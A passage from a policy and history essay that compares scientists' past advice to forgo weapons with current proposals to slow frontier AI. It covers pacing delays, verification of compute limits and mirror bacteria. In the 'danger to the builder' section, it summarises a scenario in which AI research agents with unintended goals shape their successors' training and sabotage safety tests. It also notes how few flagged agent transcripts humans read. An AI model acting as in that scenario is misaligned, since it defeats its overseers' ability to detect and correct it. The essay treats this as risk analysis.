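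All these figures are very uncertain, and for the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The figures also measure only delay. Under Anthropic's version, safety researchers can use a new model two weeks before capabilities researchers. If the model is much better at research, those two weeks could be more valuable than they would normally be, provided the company gives the safety researchers enough staff and computing power.

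Several critics wanted much more. The Swedish mathematician Häggström had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After seeing the 14-day offer, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He allows for six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off. Even if all capabilities research stopped during every 14-day wait, six waits would total only 84 days.

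Lifland's objection is more fundamental. He does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. If they need many years, the American lead is far too short for any domestic slowdown to be enough. He would have the United States pause AI research unilaterally as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

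This disagreement depends on how long it will take to make such systems safe, a technical question nobody can yet answer. If it takes one year, Amodei's approach could work with modest help from export controls. If it takes ten, only an agreement with China could provide enough time. Amodei expects careful development to make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

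Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day the delay was announced. One day's trading cannot settle what the rise means. A critic could take it as evidence that the measures cost the company little, but it could also mean that customers and investors value caution, which Amodei's strategy of competing on safety depends on.

### China and the next Congress

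The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about slowing its development. When President Xi Jinping visited in September, the White House announced steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded those steps in a note to his November essay. The hotline could help each government find out quickly whether an AI system attacking its networks is acting on orders or out of control.

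Johnson had warned that China would overtake the United States during a moratorium. To find out whether China would slow down too, American negotiators would have to make it a specific offer.

In the United States, the debate has moved towards what a federal law should contain and whether it should override the laws of the states, which have led AI regulation so far. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for negligence even if they have followed the rules. His position weakens Sacks's suggestion that the companies want to slow down to escape liability, at least in Anthropic's case.

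Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington shifts after the November elections. Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January 2027, the same month the new Congress meets. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may postpone the training again if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security.

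## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The dispute over frontier AI is still going on, but enough has happened to compare it with the older ones. Leaders rejected most of the advice in the table, at least at first.

| Case | Who advised restraint | Agreement among them | Main ground | Rival | Means of checking on the rival | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
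| Atomic bombing of Japan, 1945 | Seven project scientists, unasked | Unanimous, but the official Scientific Panel disagreed | It would start an arms race | Soviet Union, in time | Inspectors | Truman | Bomb used; he apparently never saw the advice |
| Britain's atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Two individual advisers | No; most colleagues disagreed | Security and cost | Soviet Union | None | Attlee and a few ministers | Overruled |
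| The Super, 1949 | Standing committee (GAC) | Eight of nine; split six to two on conditions | Mass killing of civilians | Soviet Union | Detecting tests from abroad | Truman | Overruled |
| First hydrogen bomb test, 1952 | Temporary State Department panel | Joint memorandum | A test would make a ban impossible | Soviet Union | Detecting tests from abroad | Acheson and Lovett | Overruled |
| Missile defence, 1967–69 | White House science advisers, then PSAC | Nearly unanimous on a large system, less so on a thin one | It would fail and speed up the arms race | Soviet Union, China | Mostly satellites | Johnson, Nixon and Congress | Thin system went ahead; treaty limits in 1972 |
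| Supersonic airliner, 1969–71 | Temporary outside panel | Joint report | Poor economics, noise | Britain and France, Soviet Union | Not needed | Nixon, then Congress | Nixon overruled the panel; Congress ended the project |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | PSAC and outside scientists | Broad | Little military use, danger of spread | Soviet Union | Almost none | Nixon | Accepted |
| MIRVs, 1970 | Standing arms control committee | Joint letter | They would reward striking first | Soviet Union | Detecting flight tests from abroad | Nixon | Overruled |
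| Frontier AI, 2025–26 | Scientists, company employees and executives | No; proposals ranged from pacing to a ban | Loss of control | China | Mostly undeveloped | Trump and the companies | Trump rejected a slowdown; Anthropic adopted short delays |

Several of these columns predict the outcome poorly. The GAC's eight members agreed that the country should not build the Super, and Truman still overruled them. The arms control committee had official standing but was also overruled on MIRVs. Ease of verification seems to predict the opposite of what one would expect. American monitors could have detected Soviet tests of hydrogen bombs and MIRVs, yet the United States went ahead with both weapons, while Nixon gave up biological weapons with almost no way of checking on the Soviet Union. Nixon's promise did not depend on Soviet conduct, so verification mattered less.

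In the American weapons disputes after 1945, advice did best when the Secretary of Defense agreed with it. His position, which the table omits, is a better guide to the outcome than the factors listed there. McNamara opposed a large missile defence in 1967, and the United States never built it. Laird opposed biological weapons in 1969. Where the advice was rejected, Louis Johnson wanted the Super, Lovett wanted to destroy the papers about postponing the 1952 test, and Laird's deputy argued against a ban on MIRV tests. This pattern is partly circular, since a Secretary can most easily oppose a weapon that the armed services don't much want. But the Joint Chiefs wanted the large missile defence, and McNamara still resisted them.

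### The rival-first argument as a formula

The rival-first argument combines a claim about what the rival will do with a claim about how much that matters. A simple model of the American choice in 1949 separates the two. Let r be the chance that the Soviet Union gets the bomb if the United States refrains, and s the chance that it does if the United States builds. Let R be the loss to the United States if only the Soviet Union has the bomb, B the loss if both have it, and W the loss if only the United States has it, each compared with a world in which neither has it. W can be a loss because even a sole owner pays for the weapon, risks accidents, and may use it and regret it.

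On average, refraining costs rR and building costs sB + (1 − s)W. Refraining is therefore better when

rR < sB + (1 − s)W.

Suppose, for illustration, that B = 40, W = 10 and s = 0.95. The expected loss from building is then 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 10 = 38.5. If R = 100, refraining is better only when r is below 38.5/100, or about 0.39. If R = 45, the threshold rises to 38.5/45, or about 0.86.

Two people who both put r at 0.6 would therefore disagree about the Super if one thought a Soviet monopoly would be a disaster (R = 100) and the other thought it only slightly worse than both countries having the bomb (R = 45). In 1949 the Joint Chiefs' view was close to the first, and the GAC majority's was close to the second. They also disagreed about r, the chance that the Soviet Union would get the bomb even if the United States refrained.

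If Sakharov was right about Stalin, American restraint would have changed nothing, so r would have equalled s. With both at 0.95, refraining is better only if R is below about 40.5, that is, only if a Soviet monopoly would be hardly any worse than both countries having the bomb. York later defended waiting mainly by arguing that R was small.

For biological weapons, B was about as large as R, because an American stockpile would hardly have reduced the harm from a Soviet one. B may even have been larger, since an American programme cost money and might have encouraged other countries to start their own.

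W has little effect on the thresholds when the rival is almost certain to follow. If sole possession brought a gain of 50 instead of a loss of 10, the threshold for R = 100 would fall only from 0.39 to 0.36. But W matters a great deal for an agreement. Suppose both governments face the original losses, with R = 100. If a government is sure that the other will refrain, it does best to refrain too, since it loses nothing that way and would lose 10 by building. If it is sure that the other will build, it does best to build, since it then loses 40 instead of 100. Both would prefer a world without the weapon, but each could end up building it for fear that the other will. Verification can remove that fear. If sole possession were a gain, each government would also be tempted to cheat, and an agreement would need some way to make cheating unprofitable.

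The formula leaves out a good deal:

- It has no term for time. A Soviet monopoly of six months would be much less dangerous than one of ten years, and York's whole case depended on that difference.
- It allows only two choices, once, so it has no place for the test bans that people proposed in 1949 and 1952.
- It treats r as a fixed number, although a government may be able to change it by making the rival an offer.
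- It has only two countries. Meselson's argument about biological weapons was largely about all the others.
- It compares consequences for one country. Fermi and Rabi thought that developing the Super was wrong in itself, and its likeliest victims would have been foreigners.

### Rivals who were not racing

A government may also greatly overestimate r. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build the atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. In 1942 German officials decided against an industrial effort to make a bomb, partly because they did not expect one in time to affect the war. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, he left Los Alamos, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

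In November 1957, soon after Sputnik, an advisory panel known as the Gaither committee warned President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union might soon be far ahead in long-range missiles. Intelligence analysts forecast that it would have several hundred by the early 1960s. By 1961 American analysts could find only a handful. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, later put the number at four, compared with about forty American missiles. He came to regard his years of work on the supposed gap as a serious mistake.

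The wartime scientists' mistake was reasonable when they made it. If R is enormous, as it was for refugees imagining Hitler with an atomic bomb, even a small r can justify building. With R at 1,000 and the other numbers unchanged, refraining would be better only if r were below about 4 per cent. But by the same reasoning, accurate intelligence is very valuable, and a government has reason to stop when the threat proves imaginary. Neither American programme stopped at that point, and by then each had its own staff, budget and further purposes.

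The hydrogen bomb was different because Soviet physicists had been working on one since the 1940s. The Americans misjudged only how far the Soviet MIRV programme had got. People who make a rival-first argument can therefore be right about a rival's intentions and still underestimate how much time there is to negotiate.

### Why leaders overruled their advisers

Fear of a rival, the most common explanation for overruling advisers, cannot be the whole one, because there was also a rival in the cases where the advice was followed. Nixon gave up biological weapons without any assurance about the Soviet programme. Congress ended the American supersonic airliner project while Britain, France and the Soviet Union were flying theirs. British ministers worried about the Soviet Union, but also about whether they could rely on the United States.

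Military and industrial interests explain the outcomes for MIRVs and missile defence well, and the weakness of those interests helps explain the end of the biological weapons programme. They explain less about the Super. No large industry yet depended on hydrogen bombs in January 1950, and the Joint Chiefs did not ask for an all-out effort until after Truman's first order. Boeing's airliner counts more directly against this explanation, because it was cancelled even though a powerful contractor, a federal agency and the President supported it.

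Prestige mattered for Britain's bomb and the supersonic airliner. It does little to explain MIRVs, which are out of sight inside missiles. Even for the airliner, the President found the appeal to prestige persuasive but Congress did not.

Secrecy seems to have done more to limit the options leaders considered than to push them consistently towards building. It kept outside critics away from the decisions about the Super and the British bomb. But the Senate let Safeguard proceed after months of public debate, and the arguments about AI have been public too. Officials reviewed biological weapons quietly and reached the result the scientists wanted. Secrecy also helps false beliefs about rivals survive, as it did with the missile gap.

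Some advisers weakened their case by resting it partly on doubts that the technology would work. The GAC's opposition to the Super faded once physicists found a workable design. But such doubts can't explain in general why leaders overruled their advisers. The critics of MIRVs assumed that the weapons would work and were still overruled. The critics of missile defence said that it would fail against a large attack, and half a century later their central argument still holds.

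Leaders also complained that scientists were straying into politics, as Attlee did about Blackett, but the evidence that this is why they rejected the advice is weak. Nixon overruled McCloy's committee on MIRVs even though many of its members were not scientists. Truman's government set aside Kennan's dissent on the Super, although he was its leading expert on the Soviet Union. When officials liked the scientists' political judgement, as with Meselson's argument about the spread of biological weapons, nobody seems to have objected that it was political.

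A better explanation is whether leaders thought they already had an adequate response to a rival with the new capability. They thought they did for biological weapons, but not for the Super or, in Britain, the atomic bomb. MIRVs fit this explanation less well, since existing American missiles could already overwhelm the defences around Moscow. The nearly finished test programme and the military's wish to cover more targets probably mattered more in that case.

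### When overruling was reasonable

An elected leader has to weigh things that a technical committee may know little about, such as what allies will do and what else the money could buy. Voters can also remove the leader for getting it wrong. Acheson's doubt that American restraint would influence Stalin now looks better founded than the GAC majority's hope that it might. British ministers were thinking about their country's relationship with the United States, and the 1958 agreement gave them part of what they wanted. A physicist may see the consequences of a weapon more clearly than others but has no special authority to decide whether they are morally acceptable.

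Refusing a technology can also be a mistake. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes research by the group AI Impacts on three valuable technologies that people avoided or adopted slowly. One is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. Restrictions on nuclear power have sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars a year. They have also led to deaths, because other sources of electricity pollute more.

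AI Impacts suggests that regulators are too cautious partly because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. A president facing a military rival has the opposite incentive. Truman would have been blamed if he had renounced the Super and the Soviet Union had then built one, but few people would ever have known if he had built a weapon the country did not need. This asymmetry gives leaders a reason to overrule advice even when it is sound.

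Whether a leader was entitled to reject the advice is separate from whether he considered it properly. Truman had good reasons to reject unilateral restraint, but nobody worked out the conditional alternative for him. Nixon's review of biological weapons was much better because the Joint Chiefs had to defend the stockpile to officials who could question them.

### The capabilities nobody remembers

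These cases can't show how often governments reject advice to forgo a capability, because most are famous for the dispute over that advice. Cases where the government agreed are easier to forget. For example, when Eisenhower followed his science advisers and refused the Army's missile defence, there was no weapon to remember and little to argue about.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas looked for such forgotten cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust without a nuclear explosion. Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, with about 200 times the yield of the largest ever tested, but it was never built. Nobody came close to building bombs with the "unlimited" power that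 had alarmed the GAC.

Maas thinks some governments held back because of real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. He argues that people later misread these cases, assuming that an abandoned technology was never practical and that governments would have raced for it otherwise. His list had grown to about 160 candidates, though he cautioned that many needed much more study.

The warning matters because the list mixes very different cases, including French hovertrains and the late invention of a weaving device, neither of which anyone rejected as too dangerous. Some of the causes Maas gives are also doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the limits of their batteries surely mattered too. He credits treaties with ending the weather control of the Vietnam era, but the United States stopped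 seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, five years before the treaty against it. The long list is good evidence that technologies are not inevitable, but much weaker evidence that expert warnings stop them.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, counting a case as a "resisted technological temptation" only if someone expected substantial value from a technology and passed it up because of harms that would not directly fall on them. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons hardly qualifies, since his advisers had told him that the weapons were worth little. The supersonic airliner also looks doubtful, because its critics expected it to lose money. The two clearest successes in the table therefore provide little evidence about whether governments can give up something they badly want.

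Even AI Impacts' own examples may not show anyone resisting a strong incentive. The group estimates that cooling the planet by geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. But the benefit would be spread across the world, so the incentive for any single company or country may have been much smaller. AI Impacts considers this the main reason to doubt its conclusions.

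Some research suggests that scientists have most influence early, when a field is small. Climate scientists long discouraged work on geoengineering. After the editor of a major climate journal broke with this norm, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. Researchers can hold back a technology with little effort by sharing a norm against working on it, but a single prestigious dissenter may be able to end that norm.

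### Mirror bacteria

The best current example of an early warning concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules could come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Known life overwhelmingly uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it could also find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants, and there might be no way to remove it.

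On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called in *Science* for a halt to the creation of mirror life and published a 299-page technical report. Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism* describes how some of them had previously worked towards mirror life, in a field that American, Chinese and European public agencies had helped to fund. Like the Franck committee, the scientists organised their own warning. But they gave it well before anyone could build a mirror organism, and several of them were among the people most likely to try.

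So far, researchers appear to have heeded the warning. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that those who issued it do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a moratorium and that two American philanthropic funders have refused to pay for such work. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) estimated that mirror bacteria were perhaps ten to 30 years away.

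Governments have done less. The Trump administration's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal funding for the "creation of mirror organisms". It was planned to take effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy covers privately funded work only in limited ways, and the administration acknowledges that a complete stop would require legislation. As of September, no government had banned the research by law, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

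Some scientists doubt the danger. The biochemist David Perrin points out in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would compete poorly and probably not survive well. Researchers can safely test parts of this disagreement by studying how immune systems and antibiotics act on mirror molecules. But to test how a whole mirror organism would spread, they would have to make one, a problem similar to the one the GAC faced with the Super.

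People also disagree about where to stop. Mirror molecules are useful in medicine, and few people want to ban them. The mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, is a harder case because it could simplify drug manufacture, but a living mirror cell would also need one. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the 2024 report, wants the line drawn well short of a living mirror cell, because a limit set just before disaster leaves no room for a small violation. The American funding policy names only mirror organisms, so it does not settle whether mirror ribosomes should be allowed.

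The rival-first argument is unusually weak for mirror life. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the United States to commit itself not to make mirror life even if it suspects others of trying. If an escaped organism would harm everyone equally, it makes no difference who created it, and R, B and W are roughly the same. Refraining is then better whenever it leaves any chance that nobody will make the organism. A second builder can also increase the chance of an escape. If two laboratories each had an independent 10 per cent chance of letting the organism escape, the chance of at least one escape would be 19 per cent.

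Someone could still want mirror bacteria to develop defences against them. The 2024 warning discusses one such defence, viruses that would infect mirror bacteria, but says it would probably not be enough. A government might also reject the science or believe it could control the organism as a weapon. Kalra and colleagues therefore recommend early talks with China and open sharing of risk assessments, because secrecy could create the competition that everyone should want to avoid.

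The scientists who warned against making mirror bacteria have not yet had to persuade a government to give up something it wanted. If nobody ever makes one, it will be hard to tell whether the warning prevented it or making one was never practical.

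## What the record implies for proposals to restrain AI

Scientists warned against mirror bacteria years before anyone could make them, whereas people who want to slow AI are trying to restrain something that companies already sell and use in their own research. In that respect AI is closer to the hydrogen bomb in 1952 or MIRVs in 1970, when engineers had made much more progress than diplomats. Scholars disagree about how instructive those cases are.

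### What scholars take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to recommend policies for AI. Several draw a warning from the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. By contrast, the superpowers agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons once each was vulnerable to the other and both stood to gain. If this is right, China is unlikely to accept a slowdown meant to protect an American lead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice that lead, which would reassure American officials more than Chinese ones.

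Other works in the review are more hopeful. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive, so a shock can briefly widen what is politically possible. Ord concluded from Soviet spying that laboratories should not leave safety research until just before they build powerful AI, because their secrets will leak and rivals will be close behind.

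Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons object that nuclear weapons are one kind of military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology. AI is also harder to detect, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree more about the danger. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and because we can learn from finding out why an agency like those for nuclear technology would fail for AI.

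This is a fair reply, but the way Hatz chose the 43 works favours it. The review left out works that discuss the analogy without recommending anything for AI, and people who think the analogy is useless are more likely to write such works.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Governments paid for the weapons in the older cases and for most of the American supersonic airliner. The hydrogen bomb would not have been built if officials had done nothing. Private companies pay for AI, so its development continues unless officials intervene. A president can therefore reject advice to slow AI without ordering anything, but following that advice requires finding the legal power to act and a way to enforce the decision.

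The civilian benefits of AI are also much larger than those of the Super. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, while nobody expected the Super to have medical uses. The same general models could do both the useful and the dangerous work, so a government can't easily give up only the dangerous work.

AI has no agreed equivalent of a weapons test. Hydrogen bombs had to explode and MIRVs had to fly before anyone could rely on them, whereas AI companies test their models constantly and in private. Even the end of training is a poor substitute because, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, a finished model can gain new capabilities without more training if given more computing power to reason with.

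Copying a trained AI model is also faster than copying a hydrogen bomb was. A spy who stole the bomb's design still needed reactors and a working fission bomb, whereas stealing a model yields the finished product. Running the model on a large scale still takes many chips.

### A danger to the builder

The most important difference for the rival-first argument is that AI may endanger whoever builds it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. On their view, superintelligence may destroy the country that wins the race to build it, along with everyone else. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt.

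*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a company gradually hands its research to AI agents, some of which have goals that nobody intended. Those agents could influence the training of the next model so that it has similar goals, or sabotage the tests that would expose the problem. The next model would be more capable and could do the same to its successor.

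This possibility changes the calculation behind the rival-first argument. In the earlier illustration, the United States lost 100 if only its rival had the weapon, 40 if both had it and 10 if only the United States had it. The rival had a 95 per cent chance of building if the United States did. Suppose that each country that builds also runs an independent risk of causing a catastrophe in which everyone loses a further 1,000. The last column gives a threshold for the chance that the rival builds despite American restraint. If the chance is above that threshold, the United States does better to build.

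| Risk of catastrophe per builder | Loss if only the rival builds | Loss if only the US builds | Loss if both build | Building is better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 39% |
| 1% | 110 | 20 | 60 | 53% |
| 6% | 160 | 70 | 156 | 95% |
| 10% | 200 | 110 | 230 | Never |

At a risk of 6 per cent, refraining is about as good as building even if it has no effect on the rival, because a second builder nearly doubles the chance of disaster. At 10 per cent, the United States should refrain even if its rival is certain to build.

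The result depends on the invented numbers and on the assumption that all builders are equally dangerous. Amodei would dispute that assumption. He argued in his November essay that the risk depends on how carefully developers work, and that AI systems "pointed in the right direction" will be among the best defences against badly built ones. If he is right, a careful country could lower the total risk by building first.

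People who doubt that anyone will lose control of AI put the risk near zero. On that view, only the first row of the table applies, and the rival-first argument keeps its old form. They can point out that the known incidents did little damage and that the feared catastrophe would require systems nobody has yet seen. These points are weak evidence about much more capable systems, but the worried side's probabilities are also guesses.

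The same disagreement affects the prospects for a treaty. A government has little reason to cheat if it thinks building superintelligence would be disastrous even for the winner, but a strong reason if it thinks the winner would gain lasting dominance. Persuading a rival government that the danger is real could therefore do as much for an agreement as inspecting its data centres.

### Chips, buildings and power

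Conditional restraint requires a way to check that the other side is complying. Most researchers propose monitoring large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a treaty would ideally ban dangerous development itself, but nobody understands the dangers well enough to define what counts as dangerous development. Large training runs are a substitute that inspectors can measure.

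According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could in principle follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its count to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

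How easily outsiders can find a data centre depends on its size. The table gives size in H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers use as a standard unit.

| Number of H100s | Approximate power | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |
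| 16 | 26 kilowatts, with extra cooling | A constant load in local electricity data |

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding them. That figure comes from a single analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. A government that tried hard might hide a data centre with 10,000 chips or even 100,000, though Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding the larger one would be difficult.

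Developers can also spread a training run across hundreds of small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall 2026) shows that electricity data could reveal many of them. A site with only 16 H100s uses as much power as about 20 American homes and, unlike most businesses, runs day and night. In one sample of 796 buildings with high average consumption, only six had such a steady load. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used similar methods against cannabis growers who were stealing electricity at sites of roughly this size, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

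An operator could still avoid detection by drawing power through a larger business's meter. In many of Parshall's scenarios, inspectors would have to visit around 30,000 sites a year, about as many as American workplace safety inspectors do. He doesn't consider sites that generate their own power. His method also needs data from utilities in the country being monitored, so it would help a government catch private offenders at home more than it would help the US government catch violations by the Chinese government.

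### Algorithms and other things nobody can see

A treaty's limit on training largely determines whether anyone can enforce it. One H100 chip running at full speed for two years performs about 6 × 10²² operations, so a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 16,000 chips. Parshall estimates about 20,000, using 32 megawatts, which satellites should be able to detect. But the published proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the lowest limit, about 20 chips could exceed it in the same two years.

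Better algorithms make the problem worse by reducing the computing power needed for a given result. Parshall estimates the current improvement at about threefold a year. At that rate, training that takes 32 megawatts today would need less than 10 in about a year, too little for satellites to detect reliably.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would therefore restrict research on more efficient training as well. If this slowed efficiency gains to 50 per cent a year, as Parshall assumes for such a treaty, the same decline would take nearly three years. But policing research is harder than counting chips, because a scientist can work out an algorithm with little equipment.

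Outsiders also can't see how a company uses its models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that governments learn about such use only when companies choose to disclose it. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI now leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Other AI systems check the agents' work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. People read about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal standards centre to set common rules for reporting these figures.

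On-site inspection helps with some of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now, but cites other researchers who think the most demanding audits, meant to catch active deception, are not yet feasible. Whistleblowers may be more useful for small sites. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), they could expose a violation even if developers had split the training across many sites.

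Inspection also exposes secrets. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes. An AI inspector might learn how fast a country can assemble computing power for a war, so governments will want to limit access. Those limits would leave uncertainty, giving opponents of an AI treaty a reason to demand more access.

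*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests a way to reduce this conflict. Data centres would contain hardware built for a single narrow purpose, and a jointly checked facility would process the information without revealing the rest. Governments would have to build and test both before relying on them.

Conditional restraint on very large training runs looks possible for the next few years. A promise not to use AI for AI research is much harder to check, and checking it requires people inside the companies.

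### Renunciation and conditional pledges

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is the closest successful precedent for unilateral renunciation. It suggests that a government will renounce a capability it thinks it can do without. The comparison with frontier AI fails because the United States has no substitute for it, and its perceived value is closer to that of the hydrogen bomb. The danger AI poses to the country that builds it could change this calculation, but only if that country's government believes the danger is real.

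The closest precedent for a conditional pledge on AI is the one Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949. Its history suggests that officials should work out the details of such an offer before a leader has to choose, which nobody did for Truman. The MIRV talks suggest that a government should also make the offer while both sides still have something to give up. China may see little reason to accept a freeze that keeps it behind, just as the Soviet Union refused to halt MIRV tests once the United States had finished its own. The comparison fails on verification, because a large nuclear explosion is easier to detect than AI development.

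Promises about how to use AI are harder still to believe. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. The penalties that deter a country from breaking such a promise today might not deter it once AI had made it far more powerful. Voters could also elect a leader with different aims. Patell and Guest conclude that the promise would be hard to make credible if rivals were certain of American dominance, but easier if they were unsure of it.

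### A halt at a threshold and a speed limit

The test ban proposed in 1952 is the best precedent for a halt at a detectable threshold. Its supporters chose a threshold that neither side had yet crossed and that each could detect the other crossing from outside. A limit on the size of training runs has the same aim, but training runs get easier to hide each year, which hydrogen bombs did not. A treaty would have to lower its limit regularly, and each change would reopen the argument about what verification is adequate.

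SALT II counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as if it carried them. An AI treaty could similarly treat every chip cluster able to carry out a banned run as a violation unless inspectors had checked it. This would avoid having to prove what each cluster was doing, but companies would resist opening so many ordinary data centres to inspection.

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement has no close parallel among the weapons cases. The nearest is the GAC's handling of the tritium reactor in 1949. The committee approved the reactor but wanted everyone to understand that it was not a step towards the Super. Similarly, a company observing a waiting period already has the new model and promises not to use it for one purpose. The GAC's experience suggests that such a promise is fragile, because the means to break it already exist.

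The comparison is imperfect because the waiting period is short and embedded evaluators could monitor how the company uses the model. The evaluators would need access to records of internal use, and someone would have to decide what counts as capabilities research. For instance, work on making a model follow instructions may also make it more useful for doing research.

Safety research also might not lower the overall risk. Hatz's review describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending more on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. A rule that paid for safety and also limited speed would partly guard against this.

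### A ban by law

Congress ended the supersonic airliner program against Nixon's wishes, so a legislature can impose restraint that a president has rejected. Political conditions for restraining AI may soon improve. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that their leaders want an AI bill.

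The supersonic airliner needed public money every year, so a majority in either house of Congress could stop it by refusing to fund it. AI companies don't need such a vote to continue, and a ban would have to pass both houses. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that even Amodei's milder proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A law would also bind only people and companies within American reach, so it would not answer the argument about China.

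### Preparing to slow down

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to slow AI without asking anyone to use them yet. Barnett and Scher similarly want an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt AI development on demand. They argue that even people who doubt the danger of losing control of AI should want one, because it would also help against terrorism and international instability.

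Daley describes a good precedent for preparing early. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent about 20 years developing and testing ways to monitor nuclear explosions, without having to wait for their governments to agree on a ban. Diplomats later used the group's ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The history of the proposed 1952 test ban and of MIRVs also supports early preparation, because governments ran out of time in both cases.

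With AI, governments may not have 20 years to prepare. They could also use preparation as an excuse for delay, paying for research on verification and never negotiating anything. Still, this proposal fits the historical record best. Leaders would have to give up very little now, and they would gain a third option besides racing and stopping alone.

### The case against restraint

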